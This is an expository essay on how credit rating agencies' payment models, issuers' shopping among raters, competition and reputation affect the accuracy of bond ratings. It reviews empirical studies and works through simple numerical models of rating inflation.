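Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied both firms' switches to issuer payment and reached a more favorable view. A company under contract with an agency should be more willing to share confidential information, which should improve the ratings. Three results support this. When issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, its later profits tended to be higher. Bid-ask spreads tended to be narrower when issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings differed, a sign that traders were less worried about trading against better-informed rivals. And agencies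 that adopted issuer payment became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those that investors still paid.

Better information would not obviously raise the average rating, since confidential news should be bad about as often as it is good. Analysts who know little about a company may rate it lower because of the uncertainty, and can stop doing so once the company shares confidential information. This would also explain why weaker companies gained the most, if outsiders had more doubts about them. A less innocent possibility is that companies mostly share good news.

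Both studies could be right. If issuer payment gives an agency better information and also a reason to be generous, its ratings may all be slightly too high but still rank bonds more accurately than before.

### Consulting fees in India

Rating agencies often sell issuers other services, such as advice on managing risk. One of these is the rating assessment, in which the agency tells a company what would happen to its rating if it merged with a competitor or bought back its shares. Fitch's chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said in 2001 that the firm had considered offering rating assessments and had seen the potential conflict, because an agency that has promised a AAA rating finds it harder to change its mind later. Fitch began selling them in 2002.

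Issuers' payments to rating agencies for other services are unusually easy to study in India, where the markets regulator has required agencies since 2010 to disclose which issuers make them. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, matched these disclosures with ratings from 2010 to 2015. Their data cover 7,083 firms in 26,760 observations, each of which is one agency's rating of one firm in one year. Only 473 of the firms ever bought other services from an agency that rated them.

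After adjusting for industry, firms that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than firms that did not. About 31 percent of the AAA observations involved such services, against less than 1 percent of those below investment grade. Most of the three-notch gap does not come from favoritism, since large and profitable companies buy more advice. The economists therefore compared ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. An agency that sold the firm other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. The difference grew with the amount paid, and the previous year's payments seemed to matter at least as much as the current year's.

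The difference was about one notch among firms that the agencies rated differently and that had at least one rating just below AA- or BBB-. Indian rules use those two grades to limit what some insurers and mutual funds may buy, so a small improvement matters a lot at those thresholds. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this larger figure because they selected the firms partly by the ratings they were trying to explain.

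Companies that paid their rating agency for consulting defaulted more often over the following year than other firms with the same rating. The difference was about one percentage point, in a sample where the average default rate was 3.8 percent. If the clients had deserved their higher ratings, either because the agency had learned about strengths that other agencies missed or because its advice had made them safer, they should have defaulted no more often than the other firms. However, the result depends on a minority of the clients, because nearly two thirds of the observations with consulting payments carried AA or AAA ratings, and no firm with those ratings defaulted. Below investment grade, the estimated difference was about 12 points, but it comes from fewer than 50 observations with such payments.

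Baghai and Becker can't rule out that companies used the consulting work to learn how to satisfy an agency's model, in which case the agency was misled and did not knowingly favor a paying client. The link between payment and ratings may also be weaker outside India. Baghai and Becker cite a small study of American bonds that found no statistical relation between the rating fee and the rating, although its estimates were too imprecise to exclude one. All the Indian agencies charged issuers for the ratings themselves, so Baghai and Becker's study measures the effect of paying an agency more, not of changing who pays.

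### Moody's becomes a listed company

The pressure to earn money from issuers can also grow without a change in who pays. Moody's belonged to the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 4, 2000, when it became a separate, publicly traded company. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou) compares the two firms' ratings of 5,722 new corporate bonds from 1995 through 1999 and 2,783 from 2001 through 2005.

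Before the listing, Moody's rated bonds 0.302 notches lower than S&P on average, and afterwards it rated them 0.286 notches higher. The shift of 0.588 notches was worth about 13 basis points of yield, or $260,000 a year on a bond of average size. The economists found no change in S&P's standards over the period. Moody's shift was larger for financial companies, for large and frequent bond issuers, and for companies that also issued many structured products.

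Moody's separate stock listing could have weakened its rating standards because it made the value of executives' shares depend on Moody's alone rather than on all of Dun & Bradstreet's businesses. Stronger rewards can lead managers to neglect standards, since revenue is easy to measure every quarter, while a decline in standards may take years to show up in defaults. The same rewards might instead have encouraged executives to protect the firm's standards, but several former employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that its culture had shifted toward revenue at the expense of standards.

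Before Moody's went public, its ratings were harsher than S&P's; afterward, they were more lenient by about the same amount. This change could simply mean that Moody's had stopped being too harsh, so Kedia and colleagues checked the ratings against actual defaults and against default estimates from a standard financial model. On both measures, Moody's became less accurate relative to S&P.

They also tested other explanations. Fitch expanded after 2000, and competition might have pushed Moody's to be more lenient, but the shift also appeared in industries where competition from Fitch had changed least. Better recoveries for creditors after default could have raised Moody's ratings relative to S&P's, because Moody's gives recoveries more weight, but they were no better in the later period. The timing doesn't suggest that trouble in the rating business prompted the listing, since Dun & Bradstreet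 had been spinning off several of its companies. But the evidence comes from one firm that changed its status once, so something else that happened inside Moody's around 2000 could have contributed.

### What a higher rating earns

An agency has a reason to inflate ratings only if higher ones bring it more money. Whether they do is hard to test because agencies rarely disclose their fees and a borrower whose rating rises has usually become safer too. Beatty, Gillette and colleagues found a case that avoids both difficulties in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (2019).

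In April 2010, Moody's and Fitch moved the debt of American states, cities and other public bodies from a special municipal scale to the scale they used for companies. More than half a million bonds received higher ratings as a result, though their default risk had not fallen. Moody's said the change did "not reflect an improvement in credit quality". S&P, which said it had always used a single scale, did not change its ratings. Texas and California collect data on the fees their public borrowers pay. In those states, borrowers that used Moody's and Fitch then paid lower interest, and both agencies earned larger fees and gained market share.

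Borrowers may have paid more partly because ratings on a common scale were more useful to investors, not only because the grades were higher. But a separate analysis that Beatty and colleagues cite found that yields fell most for bonds likely to be held by small investors, who have little other information. This suggests that the letter grades themselves mattered.

The old municipal scale had given public borrowers lower grades than companies with similar risk, so the change was not necessarily inflation. The study therefore shows that an agency can profit from giving higher ratings, but not that Moody's or Fitch raised them for that reason.

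### Investors have interests too

Charging investors instead of issuers may not prevent inflated ratings, because an investor who owns a bond, or wants to buy it, may also prefer a rating that is too high. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) describes this incentive for American insurance companies. For every $100 of corporate bonds rated A- or better, an insurer needs $0.40 of capital to absorb possible losses, compared with $1.30 for bonds in the BBB range and $4.60 for bonds in the BB range.

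If two agencies have rated a bond, the lower rating counts. With three or more ratings, the second lowest counts. Suppose Moody's gives a bond its equivalent of BB+ and S&P gives it BBB-. The insurer must use BB+ and hold $4.60 of capital per $100. If a third agency then rates the bond BBB, the second lowest rating is BBB-, and the insurer needs only $1.30. The third rating lowers the capital requirement by $3.30 per $100 even if it contains no new information.

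Insurers also like bonds that pay a high yield for their grade, because these earn more for the same amount of capital. An agency that wanted to please them would rate such bonds generously. Fazeli looked for this pattern at the Egan-Jones Ratings Company, a small agency that investors pay and whose ratings count under the insurance rules. The main test covers 768 ratings that Egan-Jones gave to recently issued corporate bonds between the third quarter of 2013 and the third quarter of 2015. It compares bonds with similar maturities, issuer debts and issuer profits, among other features.

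Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yield spreads, the extra yield over government debt. Bonds in the top quarter by spread had only about a third the odds of landing in a worse capital category as bonds in the bottom quarter. One would expect the opposite, since investors usually demand a higher yield when they see more risk. Fazeli did not find this pattern in Moody's ratings.

The result is suggestive, but the test has a weakness because Fazeli ranked each bond's spread only against bonds in the same capital category. Suppose two similar bonds, one already rated A- and the other BBB+, both pay 1.5 percentage points more than government debt. That spread is high for the first bond's category and low for the second's. If Egan-Jones merely tends to agree with other agencies, it will rate the "high-spread" bond higher without favoring anyone. The contrast with Moody's makes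 this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because Moody's normally rates a bond at issue and Egan-Jones only later. The pattern was also uneven, as bonds in the third quarter by spread did not differ clearly from those in the bottom quarter.

Other investors want ratings to be too low. Short sellers, for example, profit when a downgrade lowers a bond's price. Egan-Jones told the SEC that it did not know whether its subscribers held short positions, but its staff knew some clients' positions and had told Sean Egan, the founder and primary analyst, about them at least three times. The SEC sanctioned the firm in January 2013 for this and other false statements. The case shows that an investor-paid agency can learn what its clients want, but not that Egan-Jones changed a rating to suit them.

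*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment by Tang, Peytcheva and Li in which graduate business students played analysts at a rating agency. The students received the output of a rating model for two companies, one safer and one riskier. They gave higher ratings when an important client of the agency would gain if the company did well, and lower ratings when the client would lose. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and more likely to notice. The students had no career or professional reputation at stake, so the effect on working analysts could be weaker. It would probably also be weaker at an agency with thousands of small subscribers than at one that depends on a few large funds.

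Direct comparisons of accuracy have not settled whether issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings are better. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that charges subscribers. Rapid Ratings ranked credit risk more accurately and recognized the danger of default sooner, though its ratings also changed more often. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found neither arrangement consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Agencies also differ in their staff, models and access to companies, so comparing two of them is a weaker test of the effect of who pays than S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974.

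An investor-paid agency may improve the ratings that issuer-paid agencies give. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering it.

### Subprime ratings after the fees had gone

Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that the financial crisis shows what happens when issuers' money disappears. Lucas reports that new subprime mortgage securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and to almost nothing after that. Until at least mid-2009, S&P had no new subprime deals to win by keeping its old ratings high, and it had good reason to correct them because its reputation was under attack.

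Rating agencies were slow to correct their ratings of subprime securities. In April 2008, analysts at UBS, in research that Lucas helped write, examined the 400 subprime securities in a widely watched set of indexes. They expected 292 to lose at least part of their principal, but S&P still rated 96 of those investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, from a slightly larger group, the analysts identified 257 securities that they expected to lose all their principal. All 257 eventually did, though S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade at the time of the forecast.

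Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge credit better. Issuers had paid for ratings and regulators had required them for so long that the firm could make money without that skill. Removing the reward for inflated ratings would not restore it.

This is a useful warning against expecting quick results, but lack of skill is not the only possible explanation. S&P still rated other debt for the banks that had arranged these deals, and every downgrade amounted to admitting that an earlier rating had been wrong. Rating agencies also generally try to avoid changing ratings often. And even if Lucas is right about the analysts, two years without new fees can't show how an agency would perform after decades of depending on investors. In Lucas's own account, issuer payment helped cause the loss of skill.

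### Three claims about payment

There is good evidence that payment by issuers raises corporate bond ratings. Ratings were higher after S&P began charging issuers in 1974, when Indian issuers paid for extra services, and after Moody's came under more pressure to make money. In each case, the effect was larger where the agency or the issuer had more to gain. None of the studies fully separates the effect of the fee from that of the issuer's freedom to switch agencies. The effects were also small. Counting three notches to a category, S&P's ratings rose by about 0.6 notches, close to the shift at Moody's and twice the average difference in India. For comparison, AAA is ten notches above the highest junk grade. Payment may have had a much larger effect on ratings of structured products, where a few banks brought most of the business and analysts had more room for judgment, but the corporate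 bond studies can't show that it did.

It is less certain that payment makes ratings less accurate. The default records in India and at Moody's suggest that it does, but Bonsall found that accuracy improved when the agencies first began charging issuers. These findings may be compatible, because the Indian and Moody's studies concern stronger commercial pressure on agencies that already charged issuers. A basic fee might give an agency access to better information, and the prospect of further business might then make it less willing to act on that information.

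The claim that ratings would be better if someone else paid for them has the least support. None of the three big agencies has gone back to charging investors for its ratings, so researchers cannot study the reverse of the 1974 switch to charging issuers. Investor-paid agencies have done better than some issuer-paid competitors and worse than others. As long as regulators tie capital requirements to ratings, many of the investors who would pay for ratings also have a reason to want high ones.

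## Letting the issuer choose among raters

An issuer can get a flattering rating without influencing any agency if it can seek ratings from several and publish only the highest. Economists call this rating shopping. It biases published ratings even when every agency is honest, because investors never see the less favorable opinions. The bias would remain if someone else paid for the rating, as long as the issuer still chose the rater.

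### Previews and two fees

Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, quote congressional testimony in which the law professor John Coffee described two separate fees. An agency received the first for explaining its model to a client and indicating the likely rating, and the second only if the client then wanted the rating delivered. An issuer that disliked the likely rating could stop after paying the first fee, and investors would not learn that it had consulted the agency.

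Banks arranging mortgage deals let several agencies look at the loans and give preliminary opinions. Jerome Fons, a former managing director of credit policy at Moody's, described this practice in testimony covered by WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. Since a bank wanted AAA ratings from whichever agency it hired, it could compare how much protection each one required. On a $1 billion pool, the bank could sell $830 million of AAA securities if an agency required 17 percent of the deal to rank below the AAA tranches, but only $800 million if the agency required 20 percent. The bank could also change the loans or the tranches and ask again.

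Even with a single honest agency, an issuer can bias ratings by requesting several and using the best one. Suppose a bank submits three equally risky versions of a deal and the agency's model makes a different error on each. The bank can sell the version with the highest rating, much as a developer might rerun an AI evaluator until its system passed.

Ordinary companies have less opportunity to shop for ratings than arrangers of structured products do. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because companies publish their accounts. The arranger of a structured product can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information an agency would need.

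Some cases have become public. According to GlobalCapital's *Moody's Warns Investors On Rating Shoppers*, the mortgage investment firm C-BASS left Moody's off its tenth CDO after using the agency on the previous nine. Moody's suggested that bankers were avoiding it because it took a more conservative view of how interest rate changes could affect subprime collateral. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) collects press reports of two later cases. In 2010, Redwood Trust approached two agencies about a new mortgage security. S&P expressed reservations, and Redwood sold more than $200 million of the bonds with a AAA rating from Moody's. In 2012, Fitch's chief executive said that Credit Suisse had dropped Fitch from a mortgage deal because two competitors were willing to give it AAA ratings. An agency that has lost business would rather blame its high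 standards than its service or price, so these accounts show that issuers could shop for ratings but not how often they did.

### The best of three honest opinions

Suppose three agencies rate the same bond. Each is right half the time, one notch too high a quarter of the time and one notch too low a quarter of the time, and their errors are independent. Each agency is unbiased because its errors average out to zero. But the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest.

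The published rating is too low only if all three agencies rate too low, which has a chance of ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. The chance that no agency rates too high is ¾ × ¾ × ¾, or 27 in 64. The published rating is therefore right in 26 cases out of 64 and too high in 37. On average, it is 36/64 of a notch too high, or about 0.56 notches.

The bias grows with the number of agencies the issuer can ask and shrinks as the agencies become more accurate. If each agency rates one notch too high 5 percent of the time and one notch too low 5 percent of the time, the highest of three ratings is on average only about 0.14 notches too high.

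| Agencies consulted | Average bias in notches if each errs 25% of the time in each direction | Average bias in notches if each errs 5% of the time in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but shopping for them might have become a problem only in the 2000s. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that the trigger was the growing complexity of the securities. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, and investors don't correct for the issuer's choice among the forecasts. Agencies disagree little about a simple bond, so a second or third rating is unlikely to be much more favorable than the first. They disagree more about a complex security, so the issuer has more to gain by continuing to ask.

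Suppose each extra notch saves an issuer $200,000 and two more opinions cost $50,000. With the less accurate agencies, going from one opinion to three gains the issuer 0.56 notches on average, worth about $112,000, so the issuer profits from shopping around. With the more accurate agencies, the gain is worth about $28,000, so the issuer is better off accepting the first rating.

However, complexity encourages shopping only if it makes the agencies disagree. If all three make the same mistake, none gives a higher rating than the others, so shopping does not raise the rating. The agencies shared the mistaken house-price forecast, so shopping could add to that error but does not explain it.

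### What a missing rating tells investors

An investor who knows that an issuer consulted three agencies and published one rating can correct for the bias by treating the rating as about 0.56 notches lower. Investors could also assume the worst about any rating they don't see. An issuer with a decent second rating would then publish it to avoid suspicion, and only the worst ratings would stay hidden.

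This reasoning fails if investors can't tell whether a missing rating ever existed. An issuer may have only one rating because it wanted to save a fee. Suppose half the issuers with one rating asked one agency for a rating and the other half asked three. The average bias is then 0.28 notches. If investors lower all these ratings by that amount, they undervalue the bonds of issuers that asked one agency and still overvalue the bonds of those that asked three. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which ratings are inflated for a similar reason even though all investors are rational.

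Investors seem to make some allowance for ratings shopping. Bae, Driss and Roberts review research by Kronlund, who found that corporate bonds with only one rating tended to get it from the agency that had rated the issuer's bonds most generously the year before. The tendency was strongest for long-term and junior bonds, which are harder to rate, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts. Investors demanded higher yields on bonds where this bias was likely.

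An inflated rating can help the issuer even if investors see through it, because regulations rely on the letter grade regardless of its accuracy. Kronlund found that issuers shopped for ratings mainly for this reason. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann studied companies that added a Fitch rating to those from Moody's and S&P. The extra rating lowered yields, by about 40 basis points, only when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether the bond was investment grade and Fitch's rating qualified it as such.

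### Fitch becomes a serious competitor

More competition among rating agencies, which politicians and regulators have often called for, can make ratings more biased. In the example above, adding a third agency raises the bias from 0.38 to 0.56 notches, even though the third is just as honest and accurate as the first two. In a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, two agencies can likewise produce more rating inflation than one. However, a new competitor could also make the established agencies more careful by giving investors something to compare them with.

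Becker and Milbourn tested this using Fitch's growth in the American corporate bond market, which Moody's and S&P had dominated. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of the three agencies' ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, partly because it had merged with or bought other agencies. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in an industry group that included airlines, shipping and trucking. If competition affects ratings, those from Moody's and S&P should have changed more in real estate than in transport. Becker and Milbourn accounted for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

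When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14.2 percentage points) higher, the average company's rating from the established agencies was 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a notch. The estimate fell to one in nine when the economists compared each company with itself over time and accounted for changes in its finances. For individual bonds, it was one in 17. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

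Ratings also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn compared a low Fitch share (13.3 percent, the 25th percentile) with a high one (30.8 percent, the 75th percentile). The link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker at the high share. At the low share, companies rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times at the high share. These ratios are rough because the data contained fewer than 200 defaults, only 40 of them by companies rated investment grade.

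Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because the study measured the ratings of Moody's and S&P, which issuers could not suppress. Those two agencies gave slightly lower ratings to bonds that Fitch also rated, perhaps because disappointed issuers were the most likely to seek a third opinion. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably changed how the established agencies behaved, by reducing the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

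### The dispute over competition

This conclusion depends on why Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. If an industry became safer while also attracting new issuers who tended to hire Fitch, its ratings and Fitch's share would rise together without either causing the other. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where debt or profits were rising, or where accounting data were worse at predicting defaults, but they could test only for differences they could measure. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved industry effects and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

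Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, call the American evidence inconclusive and study 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. In their data, S&P's ratings became stricter after its regional market share grew. After an increase of one standard deviation in that share, ratings fell by 0.64 notches in the United States and 1.34 notches elsewhere.

Market share and strictness both rose over the period, so something else could have driven both. Japan provides a better test. In 2007 the SEC gave NRSRO status to a local agency, the Japan Credit Rating Agency. Moody's and S&P then lost market share in Japan, and the global agencies' ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with those of companies elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. The SEC's decision followed a change in American law, not in how the global agencies rated Japanese companies, so it is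 more likely that competition caused the rise in ratings.

But stricter ratings are not necessarily better. Hung and colleagues found no increase in default rates to justify the long-term fall in ratings, and companies with unexpectedly low ratings later had less debt. A dominant agency may be too harsh, and some of the leniency that competition brings would then correct for that.

The effect of competition also seems to depend on how the new agency tries to win business. When S&P began rating insurance companies, which only A.M. Best had rated before, it set higher standards than Best. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (as summarized by Bae, Driss and Roberts) found that the insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were safer than average for their Best grade. A strict newcomer can attract good issuers because its approval sets them apart from weaker ones with the same grade from the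 established agency. Egan-Jones, whose coverage also seems to have improved S&P's ratings, charged investors, so it had no reason to win over issuers.

Evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that from 2000 to 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after the Canadian agency DBRS did. The number of competitors alone is thus a poor predictor of how ratings will change.

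### Shopping or pressure on the rater

An agency that fears losing a deal may raise its rating to keep the business, which economists call catering. The issuer's freedom to shop for ratings creates this fear, so shopping and catering often occur together, but they leave different evidence. Suppose a bank is choosing between an agency that wants 20 percent of a deal to rank below the AAA tranches and one that wants 17 percent. If both agencies are honest, the bank hires the more lenient one, and the deal has a single rating. If the stricter agency gives in and accepts 17 percent, the bank can hire both. Investors then see two AAA ratings and may think the deal is safer than one with a single rating.

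Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid more for securities with two ratings. If shopping were the main problem, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, because the missing rating would often have been unfavorable. The study also found that the agencies made upward adjustments beyond their own models when their competitor used more lenient assumptions, and that these adjustments and the agencies' disagreements when the securities were issued were reflected in later downgrades.

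Shopping also could not have affected these tranches much. By the same economists' figures, nearly 85 percent of the AAA CDO money rated by either Moody's or S&P had ratings from both. If an issuer in the three-agency example must publish two ratings, it can hide only the lowest. The two published ratings are then on average 0.28 notches too high, half the bias of a single published rating. If investors go by the lower of the two, which is the middle rating of the three, the bias disappears.

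Evidence from other securities fits ratings shopping better. He, Qian and Strahan, whose work Bae, Driss and Roberts also review, studied mortgage securities issued from 2000 through 2006. Tranches below AAA were more likely than AAA tranches to have only one rating, and those with one rating lost more than those with several. Results for CDOs may also depend on which CDOs a study includes, since single-rated tranches of CDOs built on mortgage securities were more likely to be downgraded.

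The ratings that issuers chose not to publish would be the best evidence for distinguishing shopping from catering. If issuers were only shopping, the published ratings would be higher than the unpublished ones for the same deal, but each agency's rating would match its own analysis. If an agency were catering to issuers, its rating would rise between its preliminary opinion and its final one without any change in the deal or the information about it. Researchers rarely see preliminary ratings, so requiring issuers to disclose them would help settle the question. But shopping among honest opinions can't explain the upward adjustments that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings, because those adjustments were departures from an agency's own model, and shopping only affects which opinion gets published.

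## Why reputation did not keep ratings honest

Rating agencies have an answer to the charge that issuer payment and rating shopping corrupt their work. A rating is worth paying for only if investors believe it, so an agency that sold inflated ratings would soon have nothing left to sell. In 2008 a Senate committee asked Vickie Tillman, an executive vice president of S&P, about the consequences of poor ratings. "I mean, our reputation is everything," she replied, as Hunt (2009) reports in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*. In the 1990s the president of Moody's, John Bohn, had described his firm as being "in the integrity business", a remark quoted by Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*

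The idea that reputation keeps people honest is much older than the rating agencies. Partnoy quotes a 1763 lecture in which Adam Smith explained why merchants keep their word. Smith argued that a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more by appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating, while people who seldom deal with one another are more inclined to cheat. A rating agency resembles this dealer because it issues thousands of ratings.

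The argument that reputation keeps ratings honest has four premises: investors find out about bad ratings, they blame the agency rather than bad luck, they then stop relying on its ratings, and the agency loses more income as a result than it gained in fees. The inflated CDO ratings suggest that at least one of these premises was false, and the right remedy depends on which.

### When honesty pays

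An agency that cares only about money will inflate a rating if

G > p × L

where G is the extra income it gains by inflating, p is the probability of exposure, and L is the future income it would lose if exposed. Partnoy states the same condition for any business that might damage its own reputation.

Suppose an agency can earn a fee of 1 by inflating a rating, but would lose future income of 20 if exposed. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, its expected loss is 2, so it does better by rating honestly. With a 2 percent chance, the expected loss is only 0.4, so it does better by inflating. An agency whose reputation is worth twenty times the fee can therefore still profit from inflating whenever the chance of exposure is below 5 percent.

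The size of L also depends on who is deciding. Future income worth 20 today could be a profit of 2 a year forever, discounted at 10 percent. An executive who expects to leave in three years might count only the next three years' profits, or 6. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the executive's expected loss is 0.6, so the executive prefers to inflate the rating even though the firm's owners would not.

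Shares and stock options could correct this, because a share price should reflect profits long after the executive has left. But they work only if shareholders can see that standards are slipping. Hunt notes that options can encourage short-term thinking instead, and that some analysts hope to move to better-paid jobs at the banks whose deals they rate.

### Finding out and assigning blame

AAA securities rarely default, even if the agency is much too generous. Suppose an agency gives AAA ratings to 100 unrelated securities, each with a true default risk of 0.5 percent a year, ten times the 0.05 percent it claims. In about six years out of ten, none will default.

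The agencies point out that low-rated bonds default more often than high-rated ones. Partnoy objects that much of this record comes from corrections made after the bad news was out. In September 1998, for example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management reported losses of $4 billion, which prompted Moody's and S&P to review the credit of the major American and European banks. If an agency cuts a bond from A to CCC a month before it defaults, the last rating looks accurate, but investors who bought at A got no warning.

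Some economists doubt that anyone can tell, even afterwards, whether a rating was poor or just unlucky. Hunt replies that the agencies can't use this as a defense and also claim that reputation keeps them honest, because no agency can earn a reputation for good ratings if customers can never judge their quality.

How much investors can learn about an agency from a failed security depends on what else is failing. Suppose they believe that one agency in ten inflates its ratings, and that a AAA security has a 0.1 percent chance of failing if it was rated honestly and a 1 percent chance if its rating was inflated. If a single AAA security fails in an otherwise calm market, investors should put the chance that its agency inflates ratings at about 53 percent, up from 10 percent.

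Suppose house prices collapse, and 30 percent of honestly rated AAA securities fail along with 40 percent of inflated ones. A failure then raises the estimate only to about 13 percent. Thousands of failures would help investors tell honest ratings from inflated ones only if they knew how many honestly rated securities would fail in such a collapse, and nobody knew that in 2008. An agency that inflates ratings is therefore partly protected if its securities all fail together in a general collapse.

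Investors also had no major agency with a clean record to turn to. Fitch's chief executive, Stephen Joynt, told the Senate that its structured ratings had performed badly, like those of all the major agencies. Hunt adds that the agencies are hard to compare because they report their results differently and their grades measure different things. For structured products, S&P's grades reflected only the chance of default, while Moody's also reflected how much investors would lose.

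### Trusting investors in a boom

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that inflates ratings even though investors are certain to recognize the lie if the bond defaults. This assumption favors the reputation argument, since real investors are rarely certain after a default that the agency lied.

In the model, half the bonds are good and never default, and the other half are bad and sometimes do. An agency analyzes a bond, learns with some accuracy which kind it is, and offers the issuer a good or a bad rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and no issuer pays to publish a bad one. If a bond with a good rating defaults, investors find out what the agency's analysis showed. They forgive an honest mistake, but if the agency lied, they ignore its ratings from then on.

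Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and work out whether it is likely to be lying. Trusting investors take every rating at face value. They might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform, or managers whose rules allow them to buy only highly rated bonds. The testimony of Citigroup's chief executive suggests that large banks could also take ratings at face value.

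The mix of trusting and sophisticated investors affects the agency's choice. Suppose an issuer has 100 possible buyers, each willing to pay $5 for one unit of an unrated bond, so it can raise $500 without a rating. Anyone who believes the bond is good will buy two units at $6 each. If the agency gives every bond a good rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from it and refuse to pay $6. With 50 trusting investors, the issuer raises $600 and will pay the agency up to $100 for the rating. With 70, it raises $840 and will pay up to $340.

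The agency weighs this fee against its expected loss. Suppose its analysis is 95 percent accurate and a bad bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. If the agency gives a good rating to a bond that its analysis shows to be bad, there is a 9.5 percent chance that the bond will default and expose the agency. With $2,000 of future income at stake, the expected loss is $190. The agency rates honestly if there are 50 trusting investors and inflates the rating if there are 70.

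An honest agency must also keep its fee below $190, because if it charged more, sophisticated investors would realize that lying had become profitable and stop believing its good ratings. High fees can therefore weaken a rater's credibility even before it has done anything wrong.

Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom. More investors trust ratings then, because checking them seems less worthwhile when few bonds default. A bad bond is also less likely to fail and expose the agency. If a bad bond's chance of default falls to 5 percent, the agency's expected loss falls to $95. The agency would then inflate with only 50 trusting investors, provided that prices stayed the same.

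Better rating models would not necessarily make agencies more honest. A more accurate agency can charge issuers more, because investors who trust ratings value its good ratings more highly. But it is also more likely to be caught if it lies, since the bonds it judges to be bad are more often bad. Competition also has mixed effects on honesty. When two agencies rate a bond, each good rating adds less to the price, so an agency gains less by lying, but it probably also has less future income to lose.

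The model only partly fits the peak of the mortgage boom. Mortgage ratings did become looser in 2005 and 2006, when new deals were most plentiful. But worsening loans and slowing house-price growth should have made exposure more likely and the agencies more careful. One possible explanation is that fees and the number of trusting buyers grew faster than the risk of exposure. Another is that the agencies believed house prices would not fall far. An agency that is too optimistic about house prices underestimates both the risk of a security and its own risk of exposure, so an honest mistake could have made deliberately inflating ratings more tempting.

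### Spending a good reputation

Bolton and colleagues treat the agency's reputation as a fixed sum that it either keeps or loses. In Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), *Rating the raters*, reputation rises and falls. Investors are unsure whether the only agency in the market always tells the truth or lies when lying is profitable. An accurate record makes them more confident that it is honest, so they give its ratings more weight.

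An agency with a weak reputation has little to gain by inflating a rating, because investors would hardly believe it. It gains more by rating accurately and building trust. Once investors trust it almost completely, further honesty adds little, while an inflated rating sells for a high price. The agency can then profit from inflated ratings until investors find out, after which it must rebuild their trust. Bolton and colleagues describe this as a reputation cycle.

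Mathis and colleagues find that whether reputation keeps a rating agency honest depends on where the agency gets its income. If enough comes from sources other than complex products, the fear of losing that income keeps the agency honest. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough.

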